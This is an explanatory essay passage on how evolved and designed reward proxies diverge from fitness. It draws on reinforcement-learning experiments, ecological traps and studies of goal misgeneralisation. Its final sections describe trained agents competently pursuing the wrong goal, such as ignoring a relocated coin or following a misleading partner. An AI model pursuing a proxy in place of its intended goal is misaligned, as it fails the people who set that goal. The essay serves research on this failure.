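Drinking water benefited the agent soon afterward. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues made the delay between an action and its benefit much longer. They placed two boxes in corners of the same grid. A closed box could contain food, but once the agent opened it, the food was within reach for only one step before it escaped. An open box closed again with a probability of 0.1 per step. Each meal added a point of fitness, as before. The researchers searched 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on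 the agent's hunger and on whether each box was open, half open or closed.

In one version, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food in the first half, so it could not gain any fitness during those first 10,000 steps.

The best reward function for the second version gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. Opening a box therefore brought a hungry agent the smallest penalty, and these agents learned to do it while the boxes were still empty, so their fitness grew at a nearly constant rate once food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward gained fitness slowly at first, because they still had to learn that opening a box leads to food.

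Over the whole of such a life, the time the agent spends on empty boxes raises its fitness. Someone who watched only the first half would see that time as wasted and might call the proxy a failure. To judge a proxy, we therefore have to choose a period as well as a goal.

Agents with the best fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box until it closed, while agents with the best reward overall ran back and forth and ate from both. An open box takes ten steps on average to close, and the shortest walk between the boxes averages fewer than ten, so running between them works better in most environments. But here too a reward could be too strong, and some reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more often without stopping to eat.

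Psychologists distinguish extrinsic motivation, such as working for food, from intrinsic motivation, such as playing for its own sake. In their later paper, Singh and colleagues conclude that the two differ only in degree. Sex is more closely tied to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both are only predictors of it.

### Why the agent's limits matter

An agent can do better at a goal when it is rewarded for something else. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, trace this advantage to the agent's limitations. They write about a designer's goal, but the same reasoning applies to fitness.

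In the first experiment, the designer wants a simulated bird to eat worms. The bird lives in a 3 × 3 grid made of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When it eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can see where the worm is. It learns a model of its world and uses the model to plan a fixed number of steps ahead. From the worst position, it has to plan eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. If it plans only three steps ahead and the worm is further away, all its actions look equally worthless, so it picks one at random.

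For each planning depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best mixture of two rewards, one for eating and one for doing something the bird had not done recently in the same place. The mixture helped a great deal at depths 1 to 7. It made no difference at depth 0, where the bird acts at random whatever its reward, or at depth 8 and above, where the bird could already plan its way to every worm. In some cases, a bird with the mixed reward did at least as well as a bird that was rewarded only for eating but planned two steps further ahead.

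Other limitations called for other rewards. The table gives the average number of worms eaten per step in three more experiments.

| Limitation | Main addition to the reward for eating | Eating reward only | Best reward | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the worm from a distance | Reward for actions not taken recently | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Cannot tell two dark squares apart | Penalty for situations it predicts badly | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
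| Cannot learn that the wind depends on where the worm is | Penalty for situations it predicts badly | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

In the first row, the comparison agent keeps track of where it has already looked. In the other two rows, it always walks around the troublesome spot.

Singh and colleagues report that, over lives of 10,000 steps, the bird that could not see the worm ate about one worm on average when it was rewarded only for eating, about 61 when it acted at random, and about 409 with the best reward. The bird rewarded only for eating got stuck because its model could not represent that a worm never reappears where the bird has just eaten one, so the model kept predicting food in places where the bird had found some before. The best reward put almost seven times as much weight on doing something new as on eating, which kept the bird searching all its life.

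The dark squares caused a different mistake. A bird rewarded only for eating kept entering the dark area and leaving by the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward included a penalty that led the bird to go the long way round. Sorg's 2011 dissertation compares this kind of penalty to anxiety. The same reward also worked well in the wind, with 0.0782 worms per step, although the researchers call this evidence small and preliminary.

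The researchers had built all these worlds to show the effect, so they also tried a standard test problem in which an agent has to swing the tip of a two-part arm above a line. Rewarding the agent for the tip's height helped in all cases except when the agent represented the arm's position too coarsely to use that reward.

### Would an unlimited learner need a proxy?

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward separate from the goal. The experiment on planning depth is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, and its "unlimited" agent planned eight steps ahead in a world of nine squares. Singh and colleagues similarly argue that, in an unchanging environment, an agent could do without a proxy if it could learn for long enough with a method sure to find the best policy. But fitness depends on the agent's whole life, including the time before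 it has learned much.

The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, argue that an agent that fully understood how the world works would do strictly better by caring only about its number of descendants than by also caring about eating and sex. Without that understanding, caring about eating and sex has evolutionary value. On this view, proxies are useful only because animals are born knowing so little.

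Unlimited computing power would not make up for this ignorance. An agent with no prior knowledge would still have to find out that thirst is dangerous, and might die in the process. It also could not learn from descendants born after its death, as many are. The experiments leave out both difficulties, because their agents can sense a meal at once and never die of hunger or thirst. The results therefore probably understate how much a living animal gains from inherited proxies.

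If the best reward depends on an agent's limits, a reward that suits a limited agent may not suit a more capable one. Sorg and colleagues did not test this, because they searched for a new reward at each planning depth. A bird that could plan eight steps ahead but kept the reward suited to planning three might continue to try neglected corridors even when it could see the worm.

Some rewards help an agent learn without leading it away from the goal. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described "shaping rewards", hints that can speed up learning but leave the best policy unchanged and lose their influence as the agent learns. Singh and colleagues argue that such hints would often not be enough. In the boxes experiment, a hint would have had to last through 10,000 steps without food. A hint also wouldn't solve the problem for the bird that cannot see the worm, because the best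 plan its model can find under a reward for eating gets it stuck. These agents need a reward that permanently changes what they pursue, and such a reward can also lead them away from the goal.

### Evolving the reward

Singh and colleagues found their rewards by trying every candidate on a list, which is practical only in very small worlds. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) evolved reward functions instead. Each was a computer program, and an evolutionary system called PushGP searched for programs whose agents ate the most in the hungry-thirsty grid.

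When the programs could use only the agent's hunger and thirst, evolution found a better reward than the best one on the original list, because it could also use values between the listed ones. When the programs could also use the agent's position, the search was slower until around the tenth generation but ended with a slightly better reward. When Niekum added two or four useless inputs, each a random whole number from 0 to 4, the search slowed only a little, which suggests that the evolved programs soon stopped using them.

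These were early results in a single small world, but they show that selection can pick out a useful signal from useless ones. The useless signals were random numbers, so a harder test would include a misleading input, one that tracked food only in the environments where the rewards evolved.

Evolution may not count as a search for the best reward. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, object to treating it as maximising a single quantity. They argue that organisms in different niches can't be ranked on one scale, and that organisms only have to be good enough to survive and replicate. They also point out that many bodily variables, such as temperature and acidity, are deadly outside certain limits, so a drive to control them is more like a constraint to satisfy than a quantity to maximise.

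The objection barely weakens the main argument, because Singh and colleagues need only the premise that some rewards give an advantage over others, and they explicitly set aside whether evolution finds the best one. The objection is stronger against the idea that inherited rewards simply grow with the amount of something. Egbert's simulated cell starved with too little food and burst with too much, so it would do badly with a reward that always increased with food.

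### True fitness and the organism's estimate of it

In all these experiments, the inherited reward determines what the agent learns to do. Van Hateren's theory in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized in Artificial Agents* (2015) gives an internal proxy a different role. He distinguishes an organism's true fitness, defined as its expected rate of reproduction at each moment, from the organism's own estimate of that rate. True fitness falls when food is scarce and drops to zero at death. The estimate is spread across the organism's physiology rather than held as a single number.

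In this theory, the estimate controls how much the organism changes at random, whether by mutation or by learning. The organism changes little when the estimate is high and more when it is low, because carrying on as before would then probably end in extinction. Most changes fail, but those that succeed can multiply fast enough to make up for the failures. Van Hateren reports that the mechanism works in evolutionary simulations.

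The estimate can be wrong in several ways. It may miss something that affects reproduction, perhaps because tracking it would take too many resources. It may include the right factor but measure it poorly. Or it may include something irrelevant that the organism can't easily separate from something important. Van Hateren concludes that an organism's particular aims always serve its estimate but are "not guaranteed" to serve its true fitness. So an organism that overestimates its fitness would stick to its habits when it needed to change them.

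Van Hateren expects selection to make the estimate as accurate as the organism's resources allow. The organism uses this estimate to decide *whether* to change, so it needs to know accurately how well it is doing. To learn *what* to do, it needs a signal that guides its next step, and an accurate count of its successes may give it no guidance until it has already succeeded. This difference may explain why a perfectly accurate reward, one unit for every worm, worked worse than acting at random for the bird that could not see its worm. One therefore can't judge an inherited reward by how closely it resembles fitness. Van Hateren's theory is also hard to test in a real animal, because an estimate spread throughout the body is difficult to measure separately from everything else the body does.

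Van Hateren also considers robots that reproduce on their own but are assigned some other quantity to estimate and increase, such as their speed across a flat surface. The robots that multiplied would be those good at reproducing, whether or not they were fast. He expects the assigned goal to change gradually into one that serves reproduction, and to change faster in more intelligent agents, unless a designer could shield it from evolution and learning.

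## Which rewards evolve when only birth and death select?

Singh and colleagues scored reward functions by how much their learners ate and kept the best, and Niekum did the same with evolved reward functions. In nature there is no score, and an animal's inherited rewards become more or less common depending on whether it survives and breeds. Some simulations also work this way, with energy, births and deaths but no score. Their agents usually evolve to like food, but some populations also evolve to like poison, predators or movement that wastes energy.

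### Inherited goals and inherited habits

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe Ackley and Littman's world as a grid that held food, predators and hiding places, where agents moved around. An agent died if its energy ran too low or a predator caught it, and it could breed once it had stored enough energy.

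Each agent had two small neural networks, which are sets of adjustable connections that turn inputs into outputs. The evaluation network scored how good the agent's current situation was. It stayed fixed from birth, so it served as an inherited reward. The action network chose the next move. Learning changed this network's connections to favour moves that raised the evaluation, but offspring inherited only the connections their parent was born with.

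Agents learned from the *change* in evaluation, so this reward is hard to collect endlessly. If the change is a plain subtraction, walking from a spot rated 2 to a spot rated 5 gives +3, and walking back gives −3. A reward that arrives at every step, like the one for not being thirsty in Singh and colleagues' grid, can keep accumulating. An agent could still settle in a spot that its evaluation network wrongly rated highly.

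Ackley and Littman compared populations that could both learn and evolve with populations that could only learn or only evolve. They measured roughly how long each kind lasted before dying out, averaged over many runs. Populations that did both lasted longest, those that only learned came close behind, and those that only evolved died out far sooner, so most of the advantage seems to have come from learning.

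Early in a run, the genes for judging closeness to food varied little across the population, while the genes for the starting connections of the action network varied more. Later this pattern reversed. Ackley and Littman interpreted the change as a form of the Baldwin effect, in which a behaviour that individuals once had to learn gradually becomes innate. At first an agent had to rate food highly to learn to approach it. Once agents approached food from birth, the rating mattered less, and selection no longer kept the genes for it uniform.

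This is some evidence that an inherited goal can decay once agents are born with good habits. But greater variation doesn't show that the average agent rated food badly, and Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength. The decay should also have a limit. An agent that is born approaching food but rates it as bad will learn to stay away from it, if it lives long enough. Indifference to food is safer because it leaves the inherited habit unchanged. A missing goal should therefore survive selection more easily than a reversed one, which should survive only where agents learn slowly or die young.

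According to Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control*, Ackley also tried to improve on evolution by editing his evolved creatures' genes so that they could use resources he had noticed they were leaving unused. The edited creatures did better as individuals than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and Ackley doubted that they could last more than 300 generations. Kelly gives no population figures and no cause, but the story is a reason not to assume that birth and death select for whatever keeps a population large.

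### A taste for food and a taste for moving

In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) built a world where innate habits cannot replace rewards. Parents pass on their reward function with small mutations, but every newborn starts with a random policy and must learn how to behave.

The agents are discs that push themselves around a walled area with a left and a right motor. Each item of food gives 1 unit of energy. Simply living costs 0.001 units per step, and moving costs more. Running both motors at full power more than triples an agent's energy use. An agent is more likely to die if it is old or low on energy, and more likely to have a child if it has plenty. (The printed formula for births has them becoming *rarer* as energy rises, which contradicts the text and is probably a sign error. The formula in the researchers' later study rises with energy.)

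An agent's reward at each step is

r = w_food × n + 0.01 × w_act × |a|,

where n is the number of food items it has just eaten and |a| is the size of its motor output. Evolution can change the two weights, w_food and w_act, anywhere between −10 and 10. Kanagawa and Doya expected a positive food weight, like the pleasure of eating, and a negative motor weight, like fatigue. They started each of five runs with 50 agents whose weights were close to zero, and let it continue for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations.

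The food weight became positive in nearly all of the last 5,000 agents in every run, and in most of them it exceeded 4. The motor weight became slightly negative in three runs, as expected, but strongly positive in the other two, so those agents were rewarded for using their motors even though this used up energy.

A strongly positive motor weight greatly affects what an agent learns. Suppose the two weights are equal and motor output is expressed as a share of its maximum, as in the later study. Then 100 steps at full power give as much reward as a meal, but an agent needs a meal only every 500 to 1,000 steps to maintain its energy. (With raw motor output, as in the formula above, a single step at full power gives slightly more reward than a meal.) Most of such an agent's reward therefore comes from moving. It can survive because it can eat while it moves, unlike the agent in the last section,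 which stayed at the water and could not eat there.

### How far could chance alone go?

Weights can become large without selection. Kanagawa and Doya drew mutations from a Cauchy distribution, which produces mostly small changes but occasionally a huge one. The typical sum of n such mutations grows in proportion to n. With their scale of 0.02, half of all unselected lineages would move more than 0.02n from where they began, which is 7 units after 350 generations, ignoring the limits at −10 and 10. A food weight above 4 is therefore, by itself, weak evidence of selection.

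The food weight was positive in all five runs, which would happen only once in 32 tries if chance decided its sign. It was also consistently positive in five more runs in a larger arena. This agreement between runs is stronger evidence than the number of agents in each run, because agents in the same run share many ancestors and 5,000 of them count for little more than one observation.

The sign of the motor weight, positive in two runs and negative in three, looks random, but its size does not. By chance alone, only about 9% of lineages would end within 1 unit of zero after 350 generations. If "slightly negative" means roughly within that range, selection was probably holding the weight near zero in the three negative runs. In the two positive runs, either a chance jump took the weight to high values and selection failed to bring it back, or a reward for moving was useful.

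Kanagawa and Doya guess that the reward for moving was useful to newborns. A newborn has no experience of food, and the reward gives it a reason to move before its first meal, much as a reward for novelty kept Sorg and colleagues' bird searching. Kanagawa and Doya add that the reward could disrupt an adult that has already learned to forage, and suggest that rewards may need to change with age.

They didn't test this guess, but some of their figures fit it. The average agent lived for 6,310 steps and updated its policy every 1,024 steps, so it had time for about six updates. But a generation took roughly 26,000 to 34,000 steps, so successful parents usually bred well after the age at which the average agent died. Surviving the first few thousand steps was evidently a large part of the problem. A direct test would be to switch off the motor reward at a certain age and check whether the agents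 that had already learned to forage then left more descendants.

### When food is plentiful, or keeps moving

Kanagawa and Doya varied how hard it was to survive by changing the size of the arena while keeping the food supply the same. Shrinking the arena by a quarter made food a third denser. Agents then lived 19 times as long on average, about 121,000 steps, and ate 4.5 times as much per step. Their food weights became slightly positive but rarely large, and their motor weights showed no clear trend. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that too much food can stop evolution, because agents survive whatever their rewards are.

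That is plausible, but weak selection alone doesn't explain why the weights changed so little. Without selection, they should have drifted widely, as calculated above. But weights change only at birth, and long-lived agents in a limited space leave little room for newborns, so the small arena may have gone through far fewer generations in the same ten million steps. Comparing the arenas after equal numbers of generations would distinguish between the two explanations.

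Almost nothing evolved either when food always appeared around the centre of the arena. In that setup, the average agent lived for about 74,000 steps. Kanagawa and Doya speculate that being born in the right place then mattered more than having the right reward.

They also moved the food from corner to corner, each time after the agents had eaten 1,000 items. The motor weight was mostly negative in all five runs, although moving the food might be expected to favour a reward for moving. Life was about as hard as in the original arena, with an average lifetime of 6,794 steps, so the researchers argue that the uneven distribution of food, rather than the difficulty, made learning more important and favoured rewards that save energy. The comparison rests on few runs, though. If two of the ten runs turned strongly positive by luck, both would be among the original five 22% of the time.

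### Poor food and poison

In two further experiments, Kanagawa and Doya added a second kind of food that agents could tell apart from the normal kind and that had its own reward weight. In one experiment, this food was poor, providing only 0.2 units of energy. Agents always evolved a strongly positive weight for normal food, but their weights for the poor food ranged from negative to positive. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that disliking poor food helps an agent concentrate on better food.

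The other was a poison that took energy away. In most runs, the agents evolved to like it, though less than normal food. The paper gives the poison's energy as −0.4 in one place and −0.6 in another, so it isn't clear how harmful it was. The arena held at most 40 items of poison and 120 of normal food. If an agent met them in that proportion and ate everything, it would lose 13% of the energy it got from normal food if the poison's value was −0.4, or 20% if it was −0.6. In the other experiment, with at most 30 poor items to 90 normal ones, eating all the poor food would add only about 7% to the energy from normal food.

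A weight worth at most 7% could plausibly drift. Selection should act more strongly against a loss of 13% or 20%. But the loss is smaller for an agent that seldom encounters poison, and an agent that dies young may not learn to seek poison out. Avoiding poison could also mean passing up normal food nearby. And since each child inherits all of its parent's weights, a lineage with an excellent food weight could spread despite a bad poison weight.

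With only five runs, "most" could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that selection didn't settle the sign of the poison weight than that it favoured a taste for poison. Kanagawa and Doya similarly think that one main reward leads evolution, while the lesser ones can go in many directions.

### Predators and pitfalls

A predator should be harder to ignore than a mild poison, because a single mistake can be fatal. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) added predators to their world and let both predators and prey evolve. Besides rewards for food and movement, an agent could now get a positive or negative reward for seeing prey or predators nearby. A negative reward for seeing a predator works like fear.

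Most prey evolved fear in three of the five runs. In the other two, most evolved a *positive* reward for seeing predators. These prey also had a strongly positive reward for seeing one another, so the researchers propose that staying in groups, rather than fleeing individually, may have protected them.

About halfway through one run, the prey divided into two family lines. One mostly liked the sight of predators and formed larger groups, while the other turned away from predators more strongly and was more solitary. The fearful line came to outnumber the other between eight and nine million steps, some 140 to 190 generations after the split (at about 21,000 steps per generation). So even a reward for seeing predators can persist for a long time if another reward makes up for part of the harm.

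When Kanagawa and Doya gave the predators larger mouths, which made them better hunters, prey evolved more fear and a stronger liking for company. With more food, prey evolved less fear. In the setting with the most food, most prey had a positive reward for seeing predators, although there were slightly more predators than usual. But populations in that setting died out so often that the researchers used only 5 of 13 runs, and the surviving populations may be unusual.

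In a separate world, they replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls. Falling into one cost 10 units of energy, a severe loss for agents that needed 20 to 30 to breed, though some agents survived three or four falls. In all five runs that they reported, the agents evolved a positive reward for seeing a pitfall. (In two others, the population died out.)

Unlike the taste for poison, this was probably useful. A lot of food lay around the pitfalls, presumably because food appeared at random and agents were less likely to survive eating it in dangerous places. The sight of a pitfall therefore indicated food as well as danger. Many agents died beside pitfalls, but those that survived got enough food to breed.

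Kanagawa and Doya suggest that fear evolves more readily towards things that hunt. Their comparison of predators with pitfalls can't isolate the effect of hunting, because the pitfalls were also less deadly, stayed constant in number and had food around them. Keeping food away from the pitfalls would be a simple next test.

In the same study, the motor weight, which sets the reward for movement, became positive in all five populations of prey and stayed largely positive in the pitfall world. This makes the two positive results from 2024 less likely to be due to chance, though energy requirements differed between the studies.

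### How large a cost can selection remove?

In a small population, luck can make a slightly harmful reward universal. A standard formula from population genetics, which goes back to Motoo Kimura, gives the probability that a single new mutation eventually takes over a population of N asexual individuals:

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

Here s is the mutation's effect on the number of offspring, so s = −0.05 means 5% fewer. A mutation with no effect takes over with probability 1/N. The table compares harmful mutations with that baseline, for populations about the size of those in Kanagawa and Doya's two studies.

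| Population | Chance relative to a harmless mutation, if it costs 0.5% of offspring | If it costs 5% of offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 22 (predators) | 90% | 29% |
| 140 (agents in the 2024 study) | 46% | 0.001% |
| 350 (prey) | 11% | Practically zero |

Selection hardly distinguishes a reward that reduces offspring by 0.5% from a harmless one among 22 predators, but it removes most such rewards among 350 prey. The formula assumes a steady population in which luck varies only moderately between individuals. In the simulations, predator and prey numbers rise and fall, and many agents in the 2024 study died young, so selection was probably weaker than the table indicates.

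In the 2025 study, when predators had large mouths, their reward for eating became negative in most runs, even though they had to eat to live. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that the negative reward may have prevented overhunting. In one run that they excluded from the comparison, predators with strongly positive rewards for eating and for seeing prey died out after the prey population suddenly fell.

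Restraint would help the predators as a group, but an individual that ate more would usually gather the energy to breed sooner. With about 22 predators and only 47 to 59 generations in the default setting, chance is a serious alternative explanation. Excluding the run that ended in extinction also removed a greedy population from the results. To separate the explanations, one could put a few greedy predators among restrained ones and count the descendants of each.

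For selection to act on a harmful reward, the reward must also affect what agents do. In Ackley and Littman's world, an innate habit could keep a poor evaluation from affecting behavior. In Kanagawa and Doya's, an agent might die before it had fully learned to act on its rewards. A larger population doesn't help in either case, because the harmful reward barely reduces the number of offspring an agent has.

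Making life harsher does not reliably help either. When Kanagawa and Doya doubled the energy agents used to move in preliminary tests for the 2024 study, the population died out in all ten runs within about a million steps, so they chose milder settings that let evolution continue. Selection can improve a reward only if some agents leave fewer descendants because of their mistakes and enough others survive.

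### Rewards that only have to be learnable

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, let rewards evolve without energy, births or any other standard of success outside the rewards. Each individual consists of a reward function, written as a short program, and a policy trained on it. The system tests every policy i under every reward j in the population and records the score F(i, j). Individual i survives only when F(i, i) is the highest score that any policy gets under reward i and is also higher than the score of a policy that acts at random.

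Suppose one reward favours holding many cards and another favours drawing them quickly. If the policy trained to draw quickly also holds the most cards at the end, the reward for holding cards disappears, even though the policy trained on it learned something. One language model then looks at the whole population, picks parents and describes a change, and a second writes the replacement reward program.

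By this rule, a reward for eating poison would survive as easily as a reward for eating food, as long as its own policy earned it best. Selection can remove a reward that no policy learns to satisfy, or one that another policy satisfies better. Whether the reward is harmful makes no difference, because the system has no goal that the reward could fail to serve.

The system's benefit is more varied policies. Bolouri and colleagues ran it three times in each of four settings: a card game without a built-in aim and three simulated bodies that balance, hop or run. Its final policies were 1.8 times as diverse as those from a version without the planning model, and 2.5 times as diverse as those from a version that wrote each reward independently.

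To test whether the policies were useful for anything else, the researchers chose ten card tasks before evolution began. They later took 15 surviving policies from a run and trained another policy to switch between them. After 10,000 practice games, the switching policy won more often than not against policies trained from scratch on each task for 20,000 games. The 10,000 games don't include the training that had already gone into the 15 policies, so this method saves training only for someone who already has such a collection and several new tasks to use it on.

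## What happens when the environment changes after the proxy has formed?

In Kanagawa and Doya's simulated world, agents evolved a liking for the sight of pitfalls because food lay around them. If that food disappeared but the pitfalls remained, newborns would still inherit the liking and learn to approach the pitfalls. They would find no food there, and many would die.

Biologists call this an evolutionary trap. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) describes animals whose surroundings people have suddenly altered, so that a cue that used to lead to good decisions no longer does. An *ecological* trap is the special case in which the decision is where to live. For hatchling sea turtles, the decision is which way to crawl. They leave the nest at night and head towards the light of the open horizon, which normally leads them to the sea. On a built-up beach,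 artificial lights can send them inland, where they are unlikely to survive (Robertson and Hutto, 2006, *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*).

### A trap, or just a bad place to live?

An animal can do badly in a place without being misled by a cue, so Robertson and Hutto ask for three pieces of evidence before calling a place an ecological trap. The animals must prefer the place to an alternative, or like both equally. Some reasonable measure of their success, such as survival or number of young, must differ between the two places. Their success must be lower in the place they prefer, or in one of the two if they like both equally.

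Suppose a pair of birds raises four young by a pond but only one in an orchard. If the orchard comes to look as good as the pond, half the pairs may settle in each, and the average drops to 2.5 young per pair. Robertson and Hutto call this an equal-preference trap. In a severe trap, the orchard looks better than the pond, so nearly all the pairs settle there and the average drops towards 1, even though the pond has room.

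A bird that stronger rivals have driven into the orchard also raises one chick, but it would move to the pond if it could. Ecologists call this kind of poor habitat a sink. The difference matters most when numbers fall, because birds that dislike the orchard can then all settle around the pond, while trapped birds prefer the orchard and can all settle there. *When good animals love bad habitats*, a paper on conservation, warns that population models that overlook this difference can overestimate a population's chance of survival.

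A trap can form when a place becomes more attractive without becoming better, when it gets worse but looks the same, or when it becomes more attractive and gets worse. For example, if foresters spray a wood to kill insects, the leaves stay green, and a bird that chooses its territory by fresh leaves will settle where there is little to eat.

Good evidence for ecological traps was scarce in 2006. Robertson and Hutto found 45 papers that claimed to show a trap or that other researchers cited as showing one. Only eight measured preference in a reasonable way, and only five met all three requirements. Eighteen relied on the density of animals or nests, which can mislead because dominant animals may push others out of the place they all prefer. Another five used artificial nests, so there were no birds whose preferences they could measure.

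Mayflies are one of the clearest cases. They find water by the horizontally polarised light it reflects, which vibrates mostly in one direction. In field experiments published in 1998, Kriska and colleagues showed that some types of asphalt reflect this light too. The reflection is so even that a road can attract mayflies much more than a pond or stream can, and every egg they lay on the road dies.

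Some traps are less deadly. In an experiment reported in 2005, Weldon and Haddad created clearings with different amounts of edge for indigo buntings, songbirds that like forest edges. Older males favoured the clearings with more edge and returned to them more consistently from year to year, but birds in those clearings raised fewer young, presumably because the edges also attracted nest predators.

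Field studies like these can show that a trap exists without showing what the animal is responding to. Ten years after that review, Robertson and Chalfoun (2016), in *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation*, still described the sensory and cognitive mechanisms as poorly understood and asked for model systems in which to study them. They had living species in mind, but small reinforcement-learning agents have one advantage over any animal because the experimenter controls everything they experience in training and can then change a single thing.

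### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well trained agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The levels differ in many ways, but the coin is always at the far right.

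Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agents competently pursued something other than the coin even though the reward was correct throughout training.

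In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but this score understates the problem. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels, because a character running to the right often bumps into it on the way. The trained agent kept running when it missed the coin, and its 3.63-point advantage could simply mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

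Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by working out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even their worst agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible one. When they placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more reliably, and doing so in more levels helped further.

### Why a training score can't separate two goals

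If the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent that aims for the coin and one that aims for the end can take the same path and collect the same reward. More levels of the same kind won't favour either aim, since learning adjusts the policy only through what happens in training. Which aim the agent learns then depends on chance and on what its network picks up most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the real goal when the proxy uses simpler features or provides more frequent feedback.

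Including a few training levels that separate the goals may not be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose each level is scored from 0 to 1, and pursuing the proxy can lower the true score in a share α of the training levels. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average score is at most α below the best possible.

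Training never finds an exactly optimal policy. If it stops within ε of the best average score, and α is no larger than ε, the resulting policy can be a pure proxy-seeker. With α at 1%, for instance, it could score 0.99 in training, where the best possible score is 1, then score 0 after deployment in a world where the two goals always conflict. This proof shows only that such a policy is possible, so experiments are needed to find out whether training produces one.

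To find out which goal an agent has learned, we have to test it where the candidate goals call for different actions. Adler did this by offering *E. coli* a sugar it could not use. Langosco and colleagues built several such tests. In one maze game, a mouse trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. When the cheese's position varied during training within a region at that corner, agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

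In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked its way. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the result in a simpler maze and noted that the training goal was ambiguous, so the agent failed only if its designer had meant "line" rather than "yellow".

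A third game rewards the agent for opening chests, but not for collecting the keys it needs to open them. Each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent needed every key to get the most reward. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

A test can distinguish only between goals that the experimenter has thought of. The first CoinRun test could not show whether the agent was seeking the right-hand side of the level or the wall at the end, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on to the right every time. But its critic, the part of its network that predicts future reward and guides learning, gave the highest value to standing just before the wall.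 The coin made no discernible difference to the critic's values. The agent's movements and its predictions of reward therefore followed different proxies.

### Loss of skill or the wrong goal?

An agent in an unfamiliar setting may also stop functioning. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both kinds of failure in the same agent. The agent moves through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from game to game. In training, an expert partner often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The agent's reward depended only on its own visits, so it was never rewarded directly for following.

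When Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost competence and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always went in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the partner past the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random, even though it could observe its past rewards and so had the information it needed to notice the mistake.

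Langosco and colleagues tried to turn this distinction into a calculation. They took a path through a 20 × 20 grid and compared two probabilities. The first was the probability that an agent heading for some square would take that path, averaged over all possible squares. The second was that of a simple rule, reacting only to the cell in front, producing the same path, averaged over possible rules. If the first is larger, the path looks goal-directed, and if the reward is also low, the policy counts as misgeneralising its goal.

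The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the goal's *old* location came from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.0674 for paths that mostly wandered. The test was easy because the researchers had constructed these paths to represent the two failures. They acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger worlds.

An agent's own actions can cause the change that exposes a wrong goal. In another of Shah and colleagues' worlds, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. One agent trained in 25-step games, where monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields, which left it with fewer apples. An agent trained in 100-step games had experienced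 play without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained in 200-step games.

### Training on the levels that separate the goals

These demonstrations showed that goal misgeneralisation happens. Researchers have since tried to measure how much varied training prevents it, and to test whether a training method can find the useful variety by itself. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small grid worlds. In the first, a mouse seeks cheese that is usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. The third is a version of keys and chests.

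When levels were drawn at random from a fixed mix, agents in the corner and keys worlds misgeneralised until about 10% of the levels separated the proxy from the goal. In the dish world, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore doesn't apply to every environment.

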